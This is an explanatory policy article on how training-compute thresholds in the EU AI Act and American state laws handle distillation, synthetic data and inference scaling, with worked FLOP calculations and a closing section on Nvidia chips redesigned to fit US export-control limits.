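Lawmakers set thresholds on training compute because nobody can measure a model's dangerousness directly, and because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. Distillation weakens the link between compute and capability, because a small model can learn many of a large model's abilities from its outputs without repeating its training. The EU counts the compute used to train the small model and some of the compute used to generate those outputs, but not the compute used to train the large model.

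### Why lawmakers count computation

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its average error at this task, called the loss, falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Researchers call the formulas that describe this fall scaling laws. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use one from 2022. In simplified form, the loss is proportional to

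C^(−0.15),

where C is training compute. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by about 0.71, a cut of 29%. Cutting the loss by 2% takes about 14% more compute.

The abilities that worry regulators are only loosely related to the loss. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (2025) the skill appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Training compute is therefore a fair guide to a model's overall capability but a poor guide to whether it has a particular dangerous skill.

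Compute's practical advantages are easier to defend. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that it is cheap to calculate, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that an outsider such as a cloud company can check it. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold leaves small firms and universities alone. For a large "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, training compute is roughly

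6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in training. This formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), along with a method based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. By the hardware method, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days. Nobody does that by accident, and a developer has to reserve the chips in advance.

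### The thresholds in December 2026

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed in December 2025, due to apply from January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Issued in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |

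The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross this threshold. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

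The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has all these duties in the EU and none under the American state laws. California requires developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state, and New York's law is similar. Both laws followed President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of models above that threshold to notify the federal government and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. Pistillo and Villalobos found at the end of 2024 that about 20 models appeared to have crossed the EU's threshold and no known model had crossed the order's.

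### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation involves a teacher, which is a model that somebody has already trained, and a student, which is usually smaller.

When a language model reads "The capital of Australia is", it gives every token it knows a probability of coming next. In ordinary training the text supplies the right answer, Canberra, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make Canberra more likely. This one sentence offers no clue that Sydney is a more sensible mistake than Tuesday. In distillation, the teacher reads the same sentence and might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Tuesday almost nothing. Training then pushes the student's whole list of probabilities towards the teacher's, by reducing

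−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. The student gets a graded lesson from every token instead of a single right answer, and the teacher worked out the grades during its own training.

This method requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies usually keep private. An outside developer can instead send the teacher many questions, save its answers and train on those. Each answer carries less information than a full list of probabilities, but the developer can ask for worked solutions, check them and throw out the bad ones. Specialists often call such answers synthetic data and reserve "distillation" for training on probabilities, but political disputes about distillation are mostly about training on answers.

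Either way, the student skips much of the work of finding patterns in an enormous amount of messy text, because the teacher's outputs already reflect the patterns it found. The student's training compute includes the computation used to learn from those outputs, but not the computation the teacher used to find the patterns.

Developers would distil models even if no law counted compute, because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, used a very large model called Behemoth to train the smaller Llama 4 models.

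### Synthetic data and reward models

In a 2025 article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, the research group Epoch AI analysed what training-compute thresholds miss. One example is the computation used to generate synthetic training data, whether or not anyone calls this distillation. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model. Generating that text took about a quarter as much computation as phi-4's pre-training, the large first stage of training in which a model learns from general text. Epoch AI considers phi-4 an extreme case, but developers now use models for much more than writing training text. To train Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and it is hard to say how much of that computation should count towards Kimi K2's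 total.

Reward models are another example. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. A reward model gives the scores, so its quality largely determines what the other model learns. Building one can involve generating millions of answers. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

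Even computation that every law counts adds more ability at some stages of training than at others. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, the model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much computation as the pre-training before it. By the scaling formula above, using that computation for more pre-training instead would have cut the loss by less than 3%. Two models trained with the same total computation can therefore differ greatly in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between stages.

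### What each law counts

The European Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data) and the generation of synthetic data that isn't public. If a teacher model writes 100 answers and the provider trains on the best ten, the provider must count the compute used to write all 100.

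A provider need not count the compute that trained a teacher or a reward model toward a new model's total. It also need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. But if it builds a model by merging or continuing from existing parameters, it has to add the compute that trained them. Distillation therefore lets a provider copy a large model's abilities through its outputs without counting the compute that trained the large model.

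The position is less clear for a company that distils its own models. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from another. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that small versions of a general-purpose model are general-purpose models too. If the same reasoning applied to systemic risk, a company couldn't avoid its duties by selling only a distilled version. But a distilled model with a large pre-training run of its own could equally count as a new model. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

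Pistillo and Villalobos describe a more deliberate version, in which a company trains a large teacher above the threshold but sells only a student that falls below it. This works only if the law doesn't cover the unsold teacher. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company uses only internally may still fall under the Act. The Commission's guidelines partly support her, since they count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product. A teacher that exists to produce a commercial student arguably fits that description. The company would then have duties for the teacher even if it had none for the student.

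A company that distils somebody else's model is not responsible for the teacher. If it makes the student by modifying another company's model, it becomes the provider of the result, as a rule, only when the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. A company that fine-tunes an open model on a stronger model's answers will therefore usually have no duties as a provider.

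California's law counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It has no clause on teacher models or synthetic data. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover models distilled from a frontier model, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the final version may not include that clause.

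### One model, four totals

Suppose a developer trains a student with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the formula, that takes

6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

just under the EU threshold. Some of the training text came from a teacher with a trillion parameters, which wrote 2 trillion tokens. The developer kept the best 0.4 trillion and discarded the rest.

Writing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one. Training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust each parameter, while writing requires only the prediction. The teacher's 2 trillion tokens therefore took about 2 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write, and the 0.4 trillion that the developer kept account for 8 × 10²³ of that. We also assume that training the teacher, on 20 trillion tokens, took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

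| What goes into the total | FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The above and the answers the developer kept | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The above and the answers it discarded | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| The above and the teacher's own training | 1.33 × 10²⁶ | Yes, and above 10²⁶ |

Whether the model crosses the threshold depends on the accounting rule. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁵, so the developer would have to notify the Commission. If the developer published all the synthetic text first, the total would drop back to 9.0 × 10²⁴, but competitors could then train on the text too.

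If the teacher belongs to another company, its size is probably secret, so the developer may not know the total. A teacher with 200 billion parameters would bring the total down to 9.8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, for the same text. The guidelines also accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a reported 1.3 × 10²⁵ could be as little as 9.1 × 10²⁴.

Using the teacher's probabilities would take much more compute. If the trillion-parameter teacher had to process all 10 trillion training tokens, that would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train the student. The guidelines don't name this case, but their general rule seems to require developers to count this compute.

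### Should the teacher's training count?

If a rule counted a teacher's full training compute toward every student, a model small enough to run on a phone would exceed the threshold whenever its teacher did. The threshold could then no longer separate large models from small ones. An outside developer who trained a student would also have to report a figure that only the teacher's owner knows.

The argument for counting the compute used to train a teacher model is that developers could otherwise understate their totals. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count everything they spend on a project, including training a teacher and creating datasets. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose reported development cost of under $6 million left out the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The example is complicated because DeepSeek built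 the released version of R1 on top of V3, so each model contributed to the other. Casper and colleagues would exempt a teacher that anyone can download for free, unless the same developer released it recently, for instance in the previous six months. Without that exception, a developer could lower its total by publishing part of its own project.

Casper and colleagues would count the compute for a developer's own teacher model in full, but for someone else's closed model they would count only what the developer purchased. In the example above, a company that trained its own teacher would be at 1.33 × 10²⁶ and a company that paid for a rival's answers would stay near 1.3 × 10²⁵, even if their student models were identical.

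Pistillo and Villalobos focus on the student's ability instead. They would regulate a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or else assume that distillation saved up to ten times the compute. The second approach would count the example's 9 × 10²⁴ as 9 × 10²⁵. It doesn't require knowing anything about the teacher, but the multiplier has to be roughly right.

### How much ability can move this way?

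The evidence that distillation cuts training compute tenfold is weaker than it looks. Pistillo and Villalobos derive the figure largely from the relative sizes of students and teachers. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, the early language model BERT. DistilBERT, another student of BERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. But a student trained with much less compute than its teacher has usually lost some ability, and a model trained with similarly little compute and no teacher might also have come close to the teacher's performance. The useful comparison is between two equally good models, one trained with a teacher and one without. In the data that Pistillo and Villalobos cite for this comparison, the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

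With a saving of 2.5 times, a developer could fit the abilities of a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations under the EU's threshold. With a tenfold saving, it could fit the abilities of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, enough to reach California's threshold. Neither figure is reliable for the largest models of 2026, because most of the experiments used far smaller models.

Evidence from the market is more recent but less informative about the cause. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best model with publicly downloadable weights (parameters), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI estimated that the gap on cybersecurity tasks was six to seven months in October. Distillation could help explain such short gaps, but so could better algorithms,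 more chips or published research. The gaps also don't show that the followers' training compute is below any threshold, since a model trained partly by distillation can still use more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict how customers may use their outputs to train competing models. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in November. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers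 called it one factor among several.

Each side has an interest in its own answer, and neither has estimated how much weaker the Chinese models would be without American outputs. The dispute does show that distillation across company and national borders is common enough for governments to argue about. When distillation crosses those borders, a regulator can't rely on duties the teacher's owner already has, because those duties don't transfer to the student along with the abilities.

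### The first filter and its critics

Heim and Koessler treat training compute as an imprecise measure of danger. They argue that a threshold should decide which models a regulator looks at, and that closer tests should decide what the developer must do about them. On this view, catching a harmless model does little damage, because its developer only has to complete some paperwork and an evaluation. They also considered the threshold hard to evade, since training a model with less compute normally makes it less capable, and algorithms improve only gradually.

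The computer scientist Sara Hooker disagreed, arguing in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds ignore many techniques that make models much better without adding to their training compute. Heim and Koessler replied that she raised some relevant problems but neglected what a threshold is supposed to do.

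Some later developments favour Hooker. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much computation, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. By 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used for reasoning training, the kind of reinforcement learning that improved R1-Zero so much, was growing tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Spending more computation on each answer after training is a separate way around the threshold. Better algorithms also weaken a fixed threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* includes an estimate that they are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act, could be matched with about 6 × 10²³ three years later. This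 would happen even if nobody tried to avoid the law, so it is a coverage gap.

Meanwhile, more and more models are crossing the EU's threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany had already pushed to raise the threshold to spare their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission has a legal duty to adjust the threshold when technology requires it. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, but as of April it had not committed to a change.

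A higher threshold would widen the gap left by distillation. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶, the student model in the worked example would be far below it under the Commission's accounting, whether or not the developer counted the discarded answers. A lower threshold would cover more distilled models, but also many ordinary ones that nobody worries about.

Heim and Koessler's defence still holds for the strongest models, because the companies that spend the most on compute will probably keep producing them. It is weaker for models a few months behind, where distillation has the most effect. The EU's definition adds to this weakness by tying systemic risk to the most advanced models of the day, so the standard rises as those models improve. A student model that matches last year's best may fall outside the definition, but if last year's model could help someone build a weapon, the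 student may be able to as well.

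## Does computation spent after training escape the threshold?

What a model can do also depends on how much computation it uses each time it runs, and none of the AI laws with a training-compute threshold counts that computation. O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* cites a forecast that in 2026 organisations will spend about $23 billion on running models in the cloud and $19 billion on training them.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts, more agents

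*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential from parallel inference scaling. In sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and the developer keeps the best one or the most common answer.

Parallel attempts help most when a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 5% of its attempts, and an automatic test shows which programs work. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

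1 − (1 − 0.05)^k,

which is 40% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, the hundredth attempt is as useless as the first. Without an automatic test, another model usually has to pick the winner, and a poor judge wastes the additional attempts. In the mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), spending more on inference beats spending more on training only if the judge is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

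An agent combines the two kinds. It works through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code, and can start other agents to share the work. According to O'Reilly, one task can take dozens of model calls. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, puts the number in the hundreds, each with its own long reasoning. He imagines a cybersecurity agent built on a model trained below the EU threshold. The model passes a safety test run with an ordinary amount of computation, but the agent can list a target's weak points, try attacks one after another and look up newly published flaws.

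### How much inference replaces how much training?

In 2023, Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimated how much additional inference makes up for a given cut in training compute. The amount depends heavily on the task.

| Kind of task | Inference multiplied by | Training compute divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or unusual skills | 10 to 100 | about 10 |
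| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 | about 100 |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check, such as code and formal proofs | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Epoch AI did not expect many economically important tasks to belong in the last row. But AI companies now compete hard over coding, and code often comes with automatic tests. A cyberattack also has a fairly clear test of success, so one of the dangers that worry regulators may belong there too.

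These estimates predate the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in late 2024, which use many more tokens per answer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, repeated the exercise with public test results, grouping models by their estimated training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or 25 times, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Either figure fits the first row of the table. Smaller models also use less computation per token, so the increase in FLOP is probably smaller than either figure suggests.

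In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising once models had used enough tokens, though on most tests newer models could use more tokens before reaching that point. The benefit of extra tokens also varied by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute to train as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one, but on another test, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more.

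His data are sparse, and most of the training figures for closed models are estimates. The data also exclude repeated attempts with selection, the method in the last row of the table, where inference replaces training most effectively.

### Inference at deployment and inference during training

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, when a finished model answers its users, from inference during training, when a developer uses a model's computation-heavy answers to train another.

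Ord estimates that using ten times as much inference at deployment improves results as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. With 10,000 times as much inference, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP (a tenth of the EU threshold) might therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP (ten times California's threshold). He expects this to happen first on a small number of important tasks, where the cost per answer hardly matters.

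Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate is consistent with this example, though he thinks his findings slightly weaken it. If cutting training compute tenfold requires 14 to 25 times as many tokens, then 10,000 times as many tokens would replace a 700- to 3,000-fold increase in training compute, a range that includes Ord's figure of 1,000. The stronger objection is that scores stop rising long before a model has used 10,000 times as many tokens. Ord accepts that current methods often reach a plateau after a few orders of magnitude, but says companies are finding ways to delay it. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

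Inference during training could go further, because the gains become part of the model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its developers started with an untrained network and had it play 25,000 games against itself, each time using the network thousands of times to search through possible moves. Search made it play better but took much more computation. They then trained the network to predict, without searching, the moves it would have chosen with search, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. After 29 million games it had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Even without search it reached 3,055, which is professional level.

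Ord calls this cycle iterated distillation and amplification. He doesn't know whether it would work for language models, and as of October 2025 no company was known to have managed it. Every game of Go has a clear winner, which gave the program a reliable way to select games to learn from, but many language tasks offer nothing as reliable. Ruiloba Portilla can't observe such a cycle in public data, but he finds that its main cost is falling fast. The price of running one broad set of tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 per year.

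The EU threshold covers at least some inference during training, because the Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data. President Biden's 2023 order did not count it, according to Epoch AI. Neither counts inference at deployment. Ord warns that EU duties start only when a company puts a model on the EU market, so a company could run several cycles in private before outsiders knew how capable its models had become. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap by treating some internal use as placing a model on the market.

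The EU's rule on teachers can also let a developer stay under the threshold by training a new model each cycle. Suppose each cycle takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write the answers and 4 × 10²⁴ to train on them. If the developer keeps training the same model, its total passes 10²⁵ in the second cycle. If it trains a new model each time, the latest model's total stays at 7 × 10²⁴, because the compute that trained the teacher doesn't count. That model would then face the duties only if the Commission designated it.

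### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to take about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier that year.

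Epoch AI attributes the reversal to new methods of reasoning training. Until September 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much on pre-training as on everything after it. The new methods let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data.

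OpenAI's total spending probably didn't fall. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It also expected the next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because developers would soon have to increase the whole budget to keep improving the reasoning stage.

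Figures for 2026 come mainly from Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's record of pre-training loss on 4 December. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the original poster adds that Anthropic has since confirmed that the figure includes post-training. Another commenter points out that "most" does not rule out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

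California's threshold therefore misses most of the year's models from one of the leading companies. Epoch AI had projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord notes that Grok 4 used about 10²⁶ FLOP on post-training alone without a clear improvement in performance.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pre-training loss can't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The figures below compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on an index of overall capability. They are from Kaplan's article, as reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

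| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both reasoning models. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. Epoch AI thinks o1 probably started from GPT-4o and needed less than 10% more compute, yet its high-effort version raised the GPQA Diamond score from 48% to 77%. That gain comes from both reasoning training, which counts toward the threshold, and longer answers, which don't.

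It is hard to say how much inference and reinforcement learning each contribute. Using charts OpenAI published for a mathematics competition, Ord found that a hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* treats this comparison with caution because the charts have few points and no numbers on their compute axes. If Ord is right, inference, which laws don't count, currently improves performance more than reinforcement learning does for the same proportional increase in compute.

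Developers can also plan for inference when they design a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) shows that a developer who knows how many attempts a model will make should choose a different model size and amount of training text from one who only wants the lowest loss. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months, relative to the size older scaling laws recommend for their training compute. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so its users can afford more inference. Two models with the same compute total under the law can therefore differ in how much they gain after release.

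### What could a regulator count?

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none of them attaches duties to inference. California's and New York's laws, which the comparison omits, also set their thresholds on training compute. The EU is a partial exception because, as Ord notes, its code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to take inference into account when they assess risks. But that requirement applies to models the Act already covers, which normally don't include a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

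Ansari then rated how close twenty ways of governing inference are to use, and found that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all meter the tokens in every request, count reasoning tokens separately, identify account holders and limit each customer's use over a given period. The companies built these tools for billing and managing demand, so a regulator could ask for the records without waiting for new technology. Measuring each request's energy use is the least developed option, since no provider offers it.

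A regulator can't necessarily trust a tool just because it is ready to use. Ansari's ratings assume a cooperative provider, and none of the twenty methods is adequate against a state that runs its own models. A second person rated seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five, which supports the ratings, but the ratings all concern commercial services. When somebody downloads an open model and runs it on private hardware, no provider meters their use. Detailed records of what people ask also raise privacy problems that records of training runs don't.

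Token counts are also an imperfect measure of computation, because a token from a large model takes many more operations than one from a small model. FLOP have a weakness too, because arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to how chips compare at inference. For this reason, the index described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, introduced in November 2026 to compare chips at inference, includes memory and the links between chips.

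Limits on inference could also cause displacement. Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the maximum amount of reasoning a model can do in one call. That maximum is easy to check, but if duties depended on it, a developer could split a long chain of reasoning across a hundred calls. A limit per customer has the same weakness if one person can open several accounts. He also proposes testing models at the largest inference budget their provider allows, which would remove part of the incentive to hide ability behind a low default setting.

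### Is inference on that scale too costly to hide?

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a developer pays for training once but for inference on every request, so anyone who relies on inference at a large scale needs many chips, which are expensive and hard to conceal.

The reply is right about mass use. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write one token, so an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴. Ord's 10,000-fold increase raises that to 2 × 10¹⁸. At a million such answers a day, the model would use twice its training compute every day and keep about 46,000 H100 chips busy at half their peak speed, enough for the chips' supplier to notice.

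One such chip would take a little over an hour to produce a single answer of that kind, perhaps several hours in practice, and nobody would notice. A person who wants help with one weapon or one break-in needs only a few good answers. The computation needed for inference therefore limits how widely a dangerous ability can spread, but does little to stop a determined individual from using it.

Governments also cannot see all large-scale inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how five leading developers divide their compute between research, training and inference, made without access to the companies' own records. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it allocates its compute and promises to let independent evaluators check such figures. Even if all five developers did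 the same, their figures would leave out much AI computing, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of it probably happens elsewhere.

Another defence of the threshold is that a model trained with more compute still performs better. Ruiloba Portilla found this at every inference budget he could compare, and Ord agrees that the most capable models will probably remain those with large training runs. But, as with distillation, a model below the threshold can be dangerous even if it isn't the strongest, because additional inference can raise its performance to that of a model trained with more compute.

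Caparelli Piochi offers DeepSeek-R1 as a real case. DeepSeek trained the model with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and it matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1.

### Gap or displacement?

Most of this is a coverage gap, because the same models would very likely exist if no government had set a threshold. Reasoning models spread because they gave better results for less money. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choices for GPT-5 to competition, time pressure and a shortage of compute for experiments, and doesn't mention the law.

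Displacement would occur if a developer trained less because of a threshold and made up the loss with inference. The incentive to do this depends on how much the model will be used. Suppose a developer planned to use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but stops just below 10²⁵ to avoid the EU's duties. By Ruiloba Portilla's figures, the smaller model would need about 2.2 to 2.6 times as many tokens for the same score. On a popular product, the developer would pay for those extra tokens on every request. Total inference over a model's life often costs far more than its training, so training the larger model and complying would probably be cheaper. For a model used on a few valuable tasks, or only for the company's own research, the extra tokens would cost very little.

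A stricter rule would strengthen the incentive. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on common limits, based partly on pre-training loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects that a limit on loss would push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He is objecting to a cap rather than a threshold. Under a cap, even the maker of a popular product might find additional inference worth the cost, because it could no longer choose a larger training run.

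## Have AI rules themselves caused the shifts?

A developer might distil a large model, or spend more on inference and less on training, to avoid a compute threshold or to save money. Finding out which requires evidence about what the developer would have done without the rule.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. A response to a rule shouldn't begin before anybody expects the rule, and it should change again when the rule changes. But timing proves little on its own, because laws and technologies often arrive together, as Britain's carbon-based car tax and better diesel engines did. A product that sits just inside a limit is stronger evidence, especially if customers elsewhere have no use for it. If there are many products, they should bunch at the limit, as Japanese cars did at the steps in Japan's fuel-economy targets. The best evidence usually comes from comparing places with and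 without the rule.

American export controls on AI chips do well on nearly all of these tests.

### Chips built for one market

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began to require a licence for sending advanced AI chips to China. It aimed to slow China's military modernisation, including the military use of AI. According to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule also covered chips made abroad with certain American technology or software, so Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, couldn't avoid it by having its chips made in Taiwan.

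The rule measured two quantities, a chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Processing power, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200, for example, does 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. Link speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle.

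A chip needed a licence only if it reached both a TPP of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, and within weeks of the rule Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same TPP but links of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said publicly that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. In 2023 Nvidia also slowed the links on the newer H100 and sold the result as the H800.

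The table gives the figures from Nvidia's specifications. Density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | about 2,000 | Over both 2022 limits |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | about 2,000 | Under the 2022 link limit, over the 2023 limits |
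| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Over both 2022 limits |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Under the 2022 link limit, over the 2023 limits |
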